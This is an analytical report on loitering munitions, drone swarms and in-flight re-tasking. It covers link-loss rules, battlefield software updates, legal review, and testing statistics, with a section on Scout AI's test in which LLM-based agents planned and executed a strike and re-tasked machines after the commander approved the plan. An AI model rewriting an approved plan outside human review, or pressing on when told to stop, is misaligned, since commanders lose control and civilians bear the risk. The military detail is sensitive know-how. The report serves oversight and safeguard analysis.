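# Swarming and Autonomous Munitions That Can Be Reprogrammed During Conflict: Risks and Safeguards

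## What can be changed in a munition, and when

The Switchblade 600 is an American flying munition that a soldier launches from a tube and controls from a tablet. It can travel 80 kilometres, circle over an area and send back camera images before it attacks. If an operator sends one at an armoured vehicle and then sees civilians walking up to the vehicle, the operator can call off the attack mid-flight, keep the munition in the air and later send it at the same vehicle or another target. The maker, AeroVironment, calls these two steps "wave-off" and "recommit" and gives a flight time of more than 40 minutes (*AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, ASDNews, 2020).

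In that example, a person chose both targets. Other changes are harder to see. Programmers can load new recognition software between flights, a commander can widen the area in which a munition may search, and a group of munitions can divide up its targets in the air. Armies want these capabilities because targets move and enemies jam radio links. But people give their approval before the weapon strikes, and by the time it does, that approval may no longer fit the attack.

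### Loitering munitions, autonomous weapons and swarms

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can wait over an area before it attacks. *Loitering Munitions*, a 2017 survey from the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College, describes this waiting as a defining characteristic because it gives the person aiming the weapon time to decide when and what to strike.

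An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This follows the US military's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full. The definition also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon may count as autonomous while a person sits watching it. Nor does it matter that somebody described the target beforehand. Under the provisional wording in CCW GGE (2025), the draft of the government experts who discuss such weapons in Geneva, a weapon stays in the category even when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. (The experts have two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous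 weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).)

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the category of autonomous weapon systems is wide enough to include landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home on radars, some of them decades old. The experts' 2026 wording adds that the engagement results in loss of life, but they doubt that this narrows the category much, since debris from a destroyed object can also kill people. They prefer to specify which functions a machine performs by itself, such as finding, tracking or engaging a target. That approach is more useful for the weapons at issue here. Lundgren and Wood regard a munition that steers itself onto a tank a person has picked out as much less fraught than one that searches for tanks itself.

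The terms "loitering munition" and "autonomous weapon" overlap, but some weapons fit only one of them. A Switchblade under an operator's control is a loitering munition but need not be an autonomous weapon. A missile interceptor on a ship may be autonomous, but it cannot loiter.

A swarm is a group of munitions that exchange information and divide tasks among themselves. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a blog post on a Ukrainian defence site, sets out to correct newspapers' use of the word for any large drone attack. A hundred drones that take off together and follow pre-programmed routes are a large salvo. Drones can even arrive together on a synchronised plan without exchanging messages, and from the ground this may look like a swarm. Russia's nightly raids with hundreds of Shahed drones (an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself) count as salvos, since no public evidence shows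 those drones reassigning targets after losses.

### From a fixed aim point to the Harpy

The earliest weapons of this family could not be changed after launch. The crew of a Kettering Bug, an American pilotless aircraft of the First World War, approved a place to strike and set the aircraft's course and distance on the ground. At the end of that distance, it crashed with its explosive charge.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) introduced the Harpy in 1990. Its crew approves a search area and a target profile (the sensor pattern that a weapon treats as a target), rather than a particular target. The Harpy flies to the area, waits, and dives at a radar whose signals it detects. Its targets can include radars "whose locations were unknown at launch", according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. IAI's current brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering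 Munition* (2025), advertises the weapon as "fully autonomous". It can strike a radar without anyone having looked at that radar or at what stands beside it.

Longer flights make this worse. The Center for the Study of the Drone lists a flight time of two hours for the 1990 Harpy and nine hours for the 2016 Harpy NG. A crew that knows an area well at launch can know less about it eight hours later. This happens even when nobody changes anything in the weapon after launch, so reprogramming does not cause every loss of control.

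Later designs did not steadily reduce human involvement. In the 1990s the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA worked on LOCAAS, a small autonomous munition for hunting mobile missile launchers. The programme ended in the early 2000s because the Air Force judged the lack of human oversight too great a risk. Israel Aerospace Industries later built the Mini Harpy, which combines radar homing and camera guidance with a person in control, according to Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*.

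The Switchblade has changed in the opposite direction. It began as an operator-controlled weapon and has since gained software that recognises people, vehicles and ships, according to ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025). In February 2026 the US Army ordered a version with automatic target recognition. Its maker, AeroVironment, promises faster "detection, identification, and engagement of threats" in *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next-Generation Switchblade Systems* (2026), but does not explain how much of that work remains with the operator.

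### Four kinds of change

**Re-tasking** means giving a munition a new target, area or order after its launch or assignment. An operator does this over a radio link while the weapon is in the air; some cruise missiles also accept such orders. With the Switchblade, the operator approves a particular object on a screen, perhaps seconds before impact. Other orders are less specific. Lundgren and Wood imagine missile-armed drones that find enemy positions on a reconnaissance flight, after which their human overseers switch them to "reconnaissance and strike" mode. The overseers have approved the change of mission, but whether they also approve each target depends on the design. If the link is lost, the operator can no longer re-task the munition. It then follows its link-loss rule, which is whatever people set it to do when it can't reach its operator, and its last order may become outdated.

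**Mission parameters** are the limits people set on target types, area, duration and number of attacks. A commander or mission planner normally sets them before launch, and an operator with a working link to the munition may be able to change them later. The last human decision is then to approve these limits, and software chooses targets within them.

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone from BAE Systems' ALMA programme flew over a range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar reported that people had set the parameters and pressed the start button, and that a pilot stood by on a continuous link without stepping in. Because no person chose the vehicle, even a small change to the parameters can matter a great deal. Adding a kilometre to the search area or an hour to the flight can bring objects within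 reach that no person has considered. American policy relies heavily on these limits. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or seek the operator's input.

**New software or a new recognition model.** A field update is a change to a weapon's software or recognition model made by or for deployed forces during a conflict. Programmers at the manufacturer or nearer the front write the update, and technicians load it between sorties. Sometimes the update includes hardware. Ukrainian forces fit many types of drone with chips that carry ready-made software, and sometimes with cameras, according to weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe's Salon article *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026).

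Whoever releases an update approves a version of the software without a particular attack in mind, based on whatever tests there was time for. An operator later approves a mission that uses that version. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that developers train recognition software on thousands of images until it can pick out broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". If they retrain it, the label on the operator's screen may stay the same while the set of objects that triggers it changes. An operator who enters the same limits as the day before could then be approving different targets without knowing it. The American directive partly addresses this danger by requiring a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms or intended targets come to differ substantially from what the first review covered.

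All of this assumes that people make the update. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon that kept learning in use and altered its own program almost certainly could not pass the tests a military must carry out before fielding it.

**A new division of tasks within a swarm.** Software makes this change in flight, when a drone is lost or another is better placed. Accounts differ on what the person last approved. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, describe in *NATO Drones* software that helps determine which drone should continue a mission, based on its location, payload and chances of survival, while the operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. On that description, the machine chooses only the drone. Militarnyi describes a product of the Ukrainian company Swarmer, whose work Fink and Westlake also discuss, that gives the drones more to decide. The operator defines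 the mission and the target area, and the drones share out reconnaissance and strike roles and coordinate parts of the attack without a separate command for each decision. In that case, the operator is much closer to approving a set of limits.

Even in the narrower version, if a drone with a large warhead takes over the same target from one with a small warhead, people nearby may be in more danger than the operator accounted for.

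A single mission can involve all four. A drone may launch with a recognition model from the previous week and limits set that morning, receive a new search area in flight, and then take over the target of a drone that the enemy has shot down. Even though a person approved something at nearly every step, it is possible that no one considered the resulting attack.

### What the law asks of the person who approves

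Three principles of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, bear on these changes. Distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The principle of precautions in attack requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing means that do less harm, giving warnings where circumstances permit, and cancelling or suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

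Proportionality is the hardest of these legal duties to assess in advance, because it compares the civilian harm and the military advantage expected from a particular attack. A new target changes both. Even with the same target, the expected harm may change within an hour if a bus parks beside it. Distinction looks easier to build into a target profile, at least for a weapon that homes on military radars, but a profile such as "truck" or "person" does not by itself separate military targets from civilian ones. The duty to cancel an attack is of little use unless someone can see that the situation has changed and still has a working link to the weapon.

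### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Many of the parts in these weapons are dual-use in the ordinary sense that they serve both civilian and military purposes. IBTimes Australia lists what Ukrainian intelligence found in the V2U, a Russian attack drone: a commercially sold Nvidia computer, an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and Chinese parts from motors to batteries. Software can be dual-use too. Ukrainian soldiers now use a program that lets one operator mark a zone on a map and send several drones there on routes planned to avoid collisions. Little in that route planning depends on whether the drones carry food or explosives. Texty's *Ціла група дронів одночасно* (2026), which relays an announcement by Ukraine's defence ministry, says that one battalion used the program to double its supply deliveries in a month.

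People also call these weapons "dual-use" in a looser sense that refers to the command to call off an attack. In the form that the Center for the Study of the Drone describes, an operator cancels the attack in mid-flight and ditches the aircraft harmlessly. That command can only restrain, and it is a real advantage over a mortar shell. The Switchblade's version also lets the operator attack again, at the same target or at others. Seapower (2020) presented this as a way to avoid harming bystanders, which it can be. But an operator who has just spared one target still has an armed aircraft that will not return and has limited flight time left, which is some reason to look for another target. A precaution can then lead to an attack that nobody had considered at launch. Saying that the feature can both restrain and enlarge an attack is clearer than calling it "dual-use".

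### What was in use by late 2026

In the best-documented cases, a person chose the target or the area and software did the rest. Salon reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost its link and then struck a probable Russian tank that its operator had already selected. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators concluded that people had sent it to the area and software picked the exact aim point, probably propane tanks, although headlines said AI had guided it entirely. Wreckage of the V2U suggests that the weapon can choose targets by itself, though this is better evidence of its design than of what any one drone did. Small swarms are in combat use in Ukraine, with three, eight or at most about twenty-five drones according to Militarnyi, but neither side has them at scale. Other capabilities have so far appeared only in demonstrations,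 such as the Swedish test. In another, on a Maryland farm, an operator marked five points on the image of a tank, and five drones from the company Auterion flew the last 200 metres to it by themselves, carrying chalk instead of explosives, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of that agency's report. Glavcom's *Україна стала полігоном для роїв дронів зі ШІ*, which relays The Times of London, reports that American contractors have also shown networks of more than a hundred drones. Further capabilities have only been claimed. Fink and Westlake credit Swarmer's software with more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 but do not say in how many of them drones divided tasks among themselves. A Ukrainian maker of guidance modules advertises "full autonomy" for its advanced models. A former Ukrainian defence minister said in July 2026 that a drone with no radio link to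 a pilot had chosen its own targets in Crimea, but he gave no date for the strikes.

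## Giving a munition a new target after launch

The Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, is the best-documented example of retargeting after launch. The Block IV version entered service in 2004 with a two-way satellite link, according to *Tomahawk* (2025), a fact sheet from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. Controllers can use the link to send the missile to any of 15 alternative targets stored before launch, or to any other GPS coordinates.

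Planners can take days to study a stored target, find out who lives nearby and consult a lawyer. If a controller enters new coordinates after launch, someone has to do the same work before the missile runs out of fuel. A stored target also needs another check, because the planners' images of it may be out of date by the time the missile turns towards it.

Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a test by the US Navy and Raytheon, the missile's maker. The destroyer USS Gridley fired a Tomahawk, which took a photograph, sent it to fleet headquarters and circled pending instructions. Controllers at headquarters, not on the ship, could redirect it. The missile also transmits data on its condition, and commanders can keep it circling in case a more valuable target appears, according to *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, a US military news item from DVIDS.

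### From the report to the attack

Suppose a munition is flying toward a radar on a hill when a reconnaissance drone finds a rocket launcher in a nearby village. Redirecting the munition takes six steps.

Retargeting starts when a drone's crew reports a possible target's position, what it looks like and the time they saw it. The crew can see a launcher on their camera, but not who is inside the house next to it. They may also mistake a lorry for a launcher or get the position wrong. If they leave out the time, anyone who reads the report later may think it is current.

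Next, a commander decides whether to approve the new target. Using the report, a map and perhaps a picture, the commander must assess again whether the target is military, how many civilians the attack might harm and whether this warhead suits the place. The earlier approval for the radar is not enough for the launcher, because it rested on an estimate of the harm from a strike on an empty hill.

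An operator then turns the decision into a message. The operator may enter a wrong digit despite knowing what the commander wants, and interference may delay or block the message. Some messages pass through several links. *Potent anti-armor munition integrated into MQ-9 at Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025) describes a test in Arizona in which an MQ-9, a large uncrewed aircraft, launched a Switchblade 600. The operator steered the munition by satellite, with the MQ-9 as a relay. If the satellite connection or the relay had failed, the operator could have lost control of the munition.

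The munition's computer can check whether a new order is complete, whether it comes from an authorised sender (an enemy may try to send false orders) and whether the new target lies within the munition's range and mission parameters. These checks don't establish whether the commander's decision was right, so the computer will accept wrong coordinates in a valid message. Very strict checks are also dangerous because they may reject a genuine order to stop.

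The next step is confirmation, either by a signal from the munition that it has accepted the order or by a person recognising the target through its camera. Only the second shows what the munition is about to hit. In the Arizona test, the munition circled its target, an old T-72 tank, for confirmation before it dived. If no reply arrives, the operator can't tell whether the order was lost or only the reply. An operator who guesses wrong may send a second munition at a target that the first is already attacking.

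During the attack, an operator with live video can still see a civilian walk into view. But the video and the order to stop both arrive with a delay, and at some point the munition can no longer turn away. An operator who sends a munition to coordinates without live video may learn what it hit only afterwards.

### A report that is four minutes old

If these steps take four minutes, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h will have covered about 3.3 kilometres. If nobody knows which way it went, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres. If the munition needs another three minutes to get there, the distance grows to 5.8 kilometres and the circle to about 107 square kilometres. The search area is smaller if the vehicle keeps to roads, but other vehicles use them too.

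Retargeting can go wrong even when nobody makes a mistake. The crew's report was correct when they sent it, and the munition goes exactly where its operator sends it, but by the time it arrives the road may be empty or a different vehicle of similar shape may be there. A weapon that recognises targets by shape might attack that vehicle.

Even if the target stays at its reported position, the estimate of civilian harm can become wrong because people nearby move. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 330 metres in four minutes, enough to reach a launcher from well outside the area shown in the first picture.

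Newer links reduce the delay. According to the defence website 19FortyFive, one mode of the Tomahawk lets operators send the missile new information as a ship or vehicle moves, which works as long as somebody is still watching the target. A simpler safeguard is to give each report on the target an expiry time, after which the operator has to ask for a new one.

### Calling off an attack

The same radio link lets an operator stop an attack. AeroVironment promises on its *Switchblade 600* product page that operators can abort "at any time", but an order sent in the last instant of a dive would arrive too late.

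Israel Aerospace Industries makes a similar claim for the Harop, a relative of the Harpy that carries a camera. According to Bode and Watts (2023) in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the operator chooses where the munition waits, can change its route, inspects the target on video before authorising the attack, and can break off the attack if the situation changes. Inspecting the target and breaking off the attack do the most to protect civilians nearby, but both require a working link. Bode and Watts add that outsiders cannot verify whether crews use the Harop or the Harpy in manual or autonomous mode.

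A crew is less tempted to find a second target if it can get the munition back. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* reports that a crew can recover a Switchblade after calling it off. The temptation is probably stronger with a Tomahawk, which cannot come back and which, according to NAVAIR, costs about $3.64 million in its latest version.

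### When the link fails

There are four main link-loss rules, and each is dangerous in some situations.

| Link-loss rule | When it works well | What can go wrong | If an order to stop never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or wait | The interference is brief | The munition runs out of fuel over people, or comes back to its own troops still armed | The munition holds off for now, but may resume the old attack if the link returns and nobody has cleared the order |
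| Continue with the last order | The target is fixed and far from civilians | The target has moved, or civilians have arrived | The munition attacks the target that the operator is trying to spare |
| Attack within preset limits | Only military targets of the chosen type are in the area | Software picks an object that no person has considered | The munition may attack anything that fits its target profile until its time runs out |
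| Disarm or self-destruct | The munition is over empty ground or sea | Debris or the explosion harms people below, or the mechanism fails and leaves a live warhead | The attack ends anyway, if the mechanism works |

Suppose a munition is set to continue with its last order if it loses its link to the operator. An enemy jams the link at 12:00. At 12:01, another drone shows the operator a family next to the target, and the operator sends an order to stop. The munition does not receive the order and strikes at 12:03. For two minutes, the operator knows that the attack should not happen but cannot stop it, because the rule chosen before launch determines what the munition does.

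*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that does not represent the organisation's position, distinguishes a human decision made "live" during an attack from a process that people specified earlier and a machine carries out. A lost link replaces the live decision with the process specified earlier. It would be odd to judge whether the attackers took all feasible precautions only from the moment the jamming began, because somebody could have chosen a safer rule an hour earlier.

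If a munition waits or disarms whenever it loses contact, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, so armies have a reason not to choose these safer rules. The Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 and still struck the tank its operator had picked would have failed under such a rule. Continuing an attack without a link is defensible against a tank in an empty field but much harder to defend in a town. An operator who redirects a munition from the field to the town therefore needs to reconsider the link-loss rule along with the target. If the operator cannot change the rule while the munition is in flight, that is a good reason not to redirect it.

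A munition that loses its target needs a separate rule. Bode and Watts explain that if a radar switches off while a Harpy is diving at it, the Harpy can break off and go back to circling. The munition is then still searching, even though its attack on that radar has stopped.

Lost links also complicate attempts to define autonomous weapons by whether anyone can stop them. In 2018 China proposed "impossibility for termination" as a basic characteristic of such weapons. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American military lawyers Cherry and Johnson object that the Chinese criteria cover far too little. A munition with a stop command would fall outside them, even though a jammer can make it impossible to stop for the rest of its flight.

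### The Scout AI test

People decide on each new order for a Tomahawk, but the Californian company Scout AI is developing software that produces the orders itself. Its product, Fury, was to handle logistics first and autonomous weapons soon after, according to OODA Loop, relaying a TechCrunch report.

Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a closed test in central California. After someone entered a command, an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size) planned the mission. It passed tasks to models with about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones, which sent instructions to the software controlling those machines. Scout AI based the models on the kind used in chatbots. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of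 them flew to an unarmed truck and set off an explosive charge on impact. Jacobs writes that this happened "without real-time human intervention".

Scout AI has described the human role in two ways. In its February 2026 announcement, it wrote that the commander approves Fury's plan before the mission starts and that a person stays "in the loop for supervision" (Scout AI, 2026). In April, when it announced a $100 million investment, it described what was apparently the same test as a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission" (Scout AI, 2026). Both descriptions can be true if a person approved the plan and software did everything after that, but then "in the loop" is the wrong phrase. As Cherry and Johnson explain, it normally means that the machine stops and waits for a person before continuing. When a person only watches and can step in, the usual phrase is "on the loop".

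The plan can also change after the commander approves it. According to the February announcement, once one drone had identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the other machines and adjusted their tasks. When software re-tasks munitions this way, a commander who read the first plan may not have seen the one that leads to the explosion.

The test showed that a chain of AI models can carry a command through several machines to a strike on one truck. Neither Scout AI nor Jacobs says how many attempts it took. Scout AI also claims that Fury works with poor communications and can run large mixed fleets, and its chief technology officer says the software is designed to follow rules of engagement. An explosion next to an unarmed truck on a test site doesn't support any of these claims. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who favours military use of AI, told reporters that it is hard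 to verify that such models behave reliably. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, a mostly admiring article, jokes that the drones might make up a plan and insist on it while their commander shouts at them to stop. Scout AI expects at least another year of development before anyone can deploy the system.

### Does re-tasking give people more control?

One argument for keeping a link to the munition is that an operator who looks at a target a minute before the attack knows more than a planner who looked at it hours before, and can stop the attack if the planner was wrong. Bode and Watts, who are critical of these weapons, want states to preserve this direct human assessment of each targeting decision in real time. Without a link, nobody can act on such an assessment.

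If a munition works at machine speed, its operator may have only a moment to review a new target, or no time at all. Supervising several munitions leaves even less time for each, and approval can become a formality. Bode and Watts argue that automation can make operators' jobs harder even when it leaves them less to do, because they must understand what the system is about to do and what its limits are.

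Operators may also defer to automation, accepting a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. Bode and Watts argue plausibly that operators under pressure will lack the opportunity to question a prompt, but they do not measure how often this happens. Their evidence, a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions and studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, shows what operators are supposed to do, but not how often one has approved a target that the software got wrong. They say the lack of public data severely limits knowledge of the quality of human control, and they ask states to publish more, including how they train operators. An error rate would be the most useful figure. Researchers could measure it by showing trained operators a mix of correct and deliberately wrong suggestions, varying the time allowed, and counting how many wrong ones they accept.

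Re-tasking can also change the purpose of an attack without anyone reassessing it. Suppose a commander launches a munition to protect a convoy from an ambush. The ambushers leave, and the operator redirects the munition to a parked supply lorry. The lorry may well be a lawful target, but the commander accepted a risk to civilians to save the convoy, which is now safe. Destroying a lorry may not justify the same risk.

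Much of this disagreement comes from treating the command to stop an attack and the command to start a different one as the same. A serious doubt is enough reason to stop an attack, but starting a different one requires nearly all the knowledge that the first required. It therefore makes sense for designers to make stopping quick and redirecting slower. In *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) point out that some existing weapons already make the user set specific limits for each new mission, which forces the user to think about them. A munition could require the same before it accepts a new target. The information about the target would then be a few minutes older when the munition attacks, so this works best when the operator can see the new target live.

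### Who is the attacker after a redirection?

In the Arizona test, one person launched the Switchblade and another took over. General Atomics' *Release of Smaller Loitering Munition Further Validates Large UAS as Motherships* (2025) reports that the team passed control from a user in the MQ-9's control station to one on the ground nearer the area of operations. If the second user had picked a new target in a real war and killed civilians, investigators would have had to determine whose attack it was.

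The law places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. Kayser and Pletsch note that these people may include intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators, and call for new rules to keep each person accountable for their own part. That principle does not define where one attack ends and the next begins.

The most reasonable view is that choosing a new target starts a new attack, and that whoever chose it is the attacker, because that person had the latest information and decided what to strike. If a commander chose the target and an operator only entered it, the commander decided on the attack and the operator carried it out. The person who launched the munition is still responsible for what he or she controlled, such as the choice of warhead, the rule for what the munition does if it loses its link, and what he or she told the successor at the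 handover. If that person can still stop the munition and learns that the new attack is unlawful, he or she too has a duty to cancel it. The state is responsible for what its forces do, whichever of them chose the target.

Responsibility is harder to judge when a handover fails. The first user may believe the second has control while the second is still waiting for it, and the munition may meanwhile carry out the original order. The first user's decision would then have led to the attack, even though that user thought someone else was in control. Investigators could work out what happened only with a record of who had control at each moment and which orders the munition accepted.

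When software redirects a munition, no second person is involved. According to the post on the Red Cross blog, the decision is still human because somebody activated the weapon knowing that it might launch an attack, and other people wrote the process it follows. This keeps people responsible in principle. But a criminal trial would depend heavily on what the commander knew, and a commander who approved Fury's first plan could truthfully say that the strike came from a later one. Cherry and Johnson believe that existing law and responsible national procedures provide enough command and control over autonomous weapons. That is easier to accept for a recorded handover between two soldiers than for a plan that software rewrote on the way to the target.

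## Changing the software during a war: testing and legal review

In May 2025, lawyers and technical experts at a West Point symposium discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks. The other side's autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks as military targets, so its programmers have to change the software. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the discussion in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. They think such updates must sometimes reach troops within hours, and they ask at what point an adjusted weapon needs a new legal review.

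A few hours is not much time for a legal review or for testing whether the new software works. Both checks matter more for an autonomous weapon than for one whose operator picks the target on a screen, because an operator will probably still recognise a tank covered in tyres, while the software might not.

### From new pictures to a new version

Somebody has to notice a problem before the software can be changed to fix it. A munition that fails to detect a tank reports nothing unusual, and its crew may believe the area was empty until another drone films the tank there.

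Programmers then need pictures of tanks with tyres on them, from many angles and in different light and weather. According to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, footage from active operations is often too sensitive to move and hard to transmit. The Swedish company Scaleout and the French company AI Verse therefore plan to train models partly on synthetic data, such as computer-generated images. These images can show tyres only in the arrangements programmers think of, and the enemy may use others.

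After people have labelled the pictures, programmers retrain the recognition model, usually starting from the version already in use to save time. Training adjusts the model's millions of numbers until its answers match the labels. Testers then run the new version on pictures not used in training, including many without a tank, and test it in flight if there is time. If the results are good enough, someone with the authority to release the new version does so, and technicians load it onto the munitions.

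Ultralytics (2026), which makes the recognition software that Scaleout builds on, advertises new models in hours instead of weeks and updates of about 10 megabytes. Even a poor link of 100 kilobits per second could carry such a file in about 13 minutes, so most of the time goes into collecting pictures and checking the result. The system must also prevent the enemy from sending its own updates.

Scaleout trains its models partly on the devices themselves, a method called federated learning. According to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, an Italian article relaying an interview with chief executive Andreas Hellander, drones, pilots' tablets and other devices near the front collect images and periodically send selected updates, without the most sensitive raw data, to a computer at platoon or company level. That computer combines updates from several sources, retrains the model and returns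 it to the devices when a connection allows. Hellander would like to release several new versions in a single day or operation. His reason, given in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), is that systems lose their relevance without updates just when people need them most.

Federated learning saves bandwidth and gives an enemy less to intercept, but it makes the combined model harder to check because testers may never see the images it learned from. If one drone has learned from mislabelled images, they will have trouble finding out which one.

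### How a fix can spoil something that worked

A model uses the same numbers to recognise a tank and to tell a tank from a tractor, and training on new pictures can change all of them. If the new pictures were all taken in summer, the retrained model may start to miss tanks in snow. Engineers call this a regression, meaning that something that used to work no longer does.

The greater danger to civilians is that the model may mistake a heap of tyres for a tank if nearly every picture of tyres in the training set also shows a tank. Farmers use old tyres to weigh down the covers on their silage heaps, and people use them to build barricades.

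Programmers can also set a model to classify vehicles as tanks on weaker evidence. Suppose the old version recognises 60 out of 100 tanks with tyres and mistakes 2 out of 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks, and a looser setting raises these figures to 90 and 20. On a test set with as many tanks as civilian vehicles, accuracy rises from about 80% to 94%, even though the model mistakes ten times as many civilian vehicles for tanks.

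An area near the front might contain 5 such tanks and 500 civilian vehicles. On average, the old version would pick out 3 tanks and 1 civilian vehicle there, and the new version would pick out 4 or 5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles. Most of the objects the new version reported as tanks would be civilian, although its test score had improved. Whoever releases an update therefore needs separate test results for each kind of object, above all for civilian objects that the model misclassifies as targets.

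### Units with different versions

If a brigade releases version 8 of its munitions' software at noon, one battalion may load it at once, while another already has munitions in the air with version 7 and a third has lost its connection and still uses version 6. The same order, with the same target type and search area, can then lead to three different attacks. A crew that doesn't know which version it has can't act on a warning that version 7 mistakes fuel lorries for rocket launchers.

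The American software company Red Hat warns in *Northern lights* that inconsistent software becomes a liability as fleets grow from dozens of machines to thousands. Red Hat sells a product for this problem and says it has shown one operator updating a whole fleet without any connection to outside networks. Updating the whole fleet together would keep every munition on the same version, but a bad update would then reach all of them at once. A careful army would give a new version to a few units first and accept mixed versions for a while.

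Scaleout argues that a model trained on averaged data loses the local patterns that distinguish one place from another, and it offers to adapt the model on each device. This may well improve recognition, but it also means that a test of one munition does not cover another, because their models can differ.

In *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, Scaleout promises a record of every software version, including a digital fingerprint of the package and its training history. After a strike, investigators could use this record to establish which version the munition carried. Preventing the strike requires an additional safeguard, such as a check before each launch that blocks any munition carrying an unapproved version.

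### What Scaleout has shown so far

A BAE Systems ALMA drone running software from Scaleout found, ranked and struck an armoured engineering vehicle in Sweden in January 2026, within limits that people had set. An onboard computer did all the processing. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which draws on a report by Ars Technica and on Scaleout's own material, says the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and finished the whole mission in under 320 seconds.

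How much the ranking proves depends on what people had told the drone to look for. Tom's Hardware writes that the mission flew under human-set parameters "to engage an armored engineering vehicle". If the planners had put that type of vehicle at the top of a list, the software only had to recognise it and follow the list. A person would then have decided which target was most valuable, and editing the list later would change the weapon's targets without any change to the recognition model.

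Nearly all public information about the flight comes from the companies. According to TechRadar, BAE's release about the three-day event presents some 20 start-ups and technology companies but does not mention the strike. Neither TechRadar nor Tom's Hardware cites an outside measurement of how well the software distinguished targets from other objects. Tom's Hardware says the mission needed no communication, while TechRadar reports a continuous connection throughout. Both can be right if the link was working and the software didn't use it. In that case, the flight is some evidence that the drone can operate without a link, but the companies did not test this by cutting the link.

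The team did cut a link in a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Scaleout post dated 30 June 2026. The demonstration used two computers on the ground, one at an air base with a stable link and one in a laboratory in Uppsala. The team first degraded the laboratory computer's connection and then cut it entirely. The computer kept recognising objects at full speed, continued its "active learning" (which usually means picking out the most useful examples for training) and stored its detections. When the connection returned, it sent the backlog in a fixed order: a signal that it was working, urgent alerts, signs that its data had drifted from the model's training data, model updates and routine measurements.

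This is a company's account of its own test, and the computer that lost its connection was not in a munition. The order of the messages is sensible, since people learn that the model may have become unreliable before they receive its updates. But making a good update is harder than sending one, and Tom's Hardware gives no figures on whether the model recognised objects better or worse after the updates. It also does not describe a munition that received a new model between sorties and then used it to find a target, which the army in the tyre scenario needs.

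Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), a company brochure, promises "continuous, autonomous learning that adapts to each node's environment". This may be harmless in a camera that watches an airfield, but in a munition it would raise Lundgren and Wood's objection that a weapon that alters its own program could hardly pass the tests before fielding. Scaleout's system could avoid the problem if the devices only collected training data and people tested each combined version before any munition used it.

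### How many trials are enough

Suppose the new version completes 300 independent trials without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but they can't say that it is zero.

If no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. After 100 trials without a failure, testers can rule out rates above about 3%. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and testers then need about 473 trials in total, with no further failure, to get it below 1%.

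Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often an army uses the weapon. At 1,000 attacks a month, it means ten failed attacks a month, while a rate of one in 10,000 means about one every ten months. Testers also need to define "failure", because missing a tank is a different failure from attacking a bus, and 300 trials with tanks don't measure how often the weapon would attack a bus.

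By the same rule of evidence, one successful strike on one vehicle excludes only failure rates above 95%. The January flight is therefore statistically compatible with a drone that fails nine times out of ten. The drone may be more reliable than that, but the evidence must come from other tests.

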